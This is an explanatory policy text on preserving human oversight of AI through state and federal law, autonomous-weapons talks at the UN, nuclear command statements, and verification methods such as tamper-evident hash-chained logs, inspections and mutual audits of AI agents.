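The Justice Department's first target was Colorado, whose AI law was the only one the order named, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports. As passed in 2024, the law let people appeal certain harmful AI decisions, such as a rejected job application, with human review where technically feasible. xAI sued on April 9, 2026. Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes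 in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. That argument concerns the law's discrimination provisions, but a ruling against the whole law would also remove the right to human review. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request to block it, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes.

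A state law that only requires human review would probably be harder to defeat in court. The administration argues that some state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.

### The bills in Congress

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would require audits of the largest AI developers twice a year and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

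The draft federal bill would override state laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). California's law on insurance denials would probably survive because it regulates how insurers use AI. A state law requiring developers to build approval screens into their agents might be overridden.

On October 16, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Human-review laws will stay in force if the new wording covers only state rules on catastrophic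 risk. But if it covers any state rule on what an AI system may do, it could remove limits on AI that denies insurance claims or prescribes drugs.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) points out that AI bills must still survive a veto by a president who favors light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible.

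In a likely bargain, Democrats would get stricter duties for AI developers, and companies would get relief from state laws. Such a deal could weaken human oversight by overriding state rules on how AI is used while setting national rules only for how it is developed.

### American policy on autonomous weapons

Military rivalry can erode human oversight much as price competition does, because a weapon that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. In August 2026, the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that a race toward greater autonomy in weapons was "already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

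A Pentagon directive from 2012, updated in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A ship facing dozens of incoming missiles, for example, may need to fire faster than its crew could approve each shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

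The directive binds the Pentagon's own staff, but the Pentagon can change it. Other countries can read it but have no right to check whether American forces follow it.

### The UN talks

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted possible rules. In its *Rolling text* (2025), an autonomous weapon is one that identifies, selects and engages a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To provide it, countries should:

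- limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks;
- prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable itself.

These measures are more like an AI agent's spending cap and stop button than a checkpoint where a person must approve each action. A commander could set the limits and then let the weapon choose targets within them. When the group finished its work, Türkiye said for the record that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript.

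The ICRC supported the group's later draft as a basis for a treaty but wanted stricter limits. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

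Another United Nations transcript records that the experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026, without deciding whether the rules should be binding. The treaty's members met in Geneva in November. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 countries supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. On November 21 the members agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an agreement and to decide its legal form afterwards.

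The talks have created no new binding duty of human control. Countries must still obey the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians whatever the technology. The 2025 draft leaves each country to investigate its own violations and does not provide for outside inspectors.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one elsewhere without Russian or American consent. Campaigners and sympathetic governments did this with the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty written this way could set a strict standard for its members but leave out the countries most involved in the race.

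### Human control of nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political statement creates no legal duty and gives neither country a way to inspect the other's command system.

The statement also covers only the decision itself. An AI system could still detect an apparent attack and recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to decide might accept its advice, without the independent reason for doubt that Stanislav Petrov had in 1983.

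Both countries still have a strong reason to keep this promise without inspections, because an accidental nuclear war would devastate both. Conventional weapons create much less shared danger. A country that lets its drones choose targets may gain an advantage while its enemy bears most of the harm from mistakes.

### Why oversight is harder to verify than missiles

New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Each side could use satellites to see the other's missile silos, submarines and bombers, and the treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could visit a base and count the warheads on a selected missile.

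Human approval leaves much less evidence. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look the same as one that does not, and both can destroy the same target. According to Swissinfo, the UN and the ICRC could not confirm before the November conference whether anyone had ever used an autonomous weapon. News reports of AI-assisted drones in Ukraine did not rule out human control.

Even if inspectors confirmed that a drone required human approval, its owner could remove the approval step with a software update after they left. A country that tried to prove its compliance might also have to reveal how its weapons choose targets, which could help an enemy evade them.

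### Logs, inspections and shared audits

One proposal is to keep logs that nobody can change without leaving evidence. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), describes such logs for AI agents, along with identifiers that link each action to an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes ways to trace actions to an agent's users. In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested keeping protected records of human control over weapons.

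A country can keep such a log without immediately revealing secrets. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the code before it. At the end of each day, the country sends only the final code to a rival or an international body. If investigators later question an attack, the country shows them the log and they recalculate the codes. If an entry has been changed since the final code was sent, the recalculated code will not match it.

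This proves that nobody changed the log after sending the code, but not that the entries were true. A program could have recorded approvals that no person gave. Investigators could find some false logs by comparing them with outside evidence. It would be suspicious if an observed attack were missing from the log. It would also be suspicious if two officers had given 500 approvals in an hour, since they would have had an average of about 14 seconds for each.

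Inspectors could also run tests, such as cutting a drone's link to its operator during an exercise to see whether the drone still attacks, or showing operators wrong targets and counting how many they approve. These tests would show what the weapon can do that day and how carefully the operators review targets, but not what happens in a war, when operators are tired and commanders want faster attacks.

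Governments could accept each other's audits of commercial agents. The United States and the EU already accept many of each other's drug factory inspections, after assessing each other's inspectors. Under a similar agreement, an American auditor could test the oversight controls of an AI product to be sold in Europe. The EU AI Act lets foreign bodies assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but this provision would not help with most hiring agents, because their providers assess their own systems.

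Companies could choose auditors from the most lenient country, just as they could choose the most lenient of several competing private regulators. Each government would therefore need the right to recheck a sample of the other's audits and to stop accepting them. Governments also need their own experts. Uuk describes a November 2026 open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify AI developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

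### International texts on civilian agents

Governments have done less to set specific rules for civilian AI agents. The most relevant treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, requires countries that ratify it to provide adequate oversight of AI systems. It has no rules specifically for agents and does not identify which actions need human approval. It also lets each country choose how to address the risks from private companies.

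The texts from 2026 are advisory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* came out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution and discusses risks from many agents interacting. The Financial Stability Board's draft practices for AI in finance are recommendations that national regulators would have to turn into rules.

Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU, which had so far failed to persuade Trump, renewed its push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN after the American elections. The open letter also asked the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

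Existing international law may help in the meantime. Just Security published an argument that global governance of agents should build on law that was not written for AI. For example, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that a country may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another country's rights. That duty could apply if a government did nothing after learning that agents running in data centers on its territory were attacking foreign hospitals. But it would not require a company to have a person approve the refunds its agents issue.
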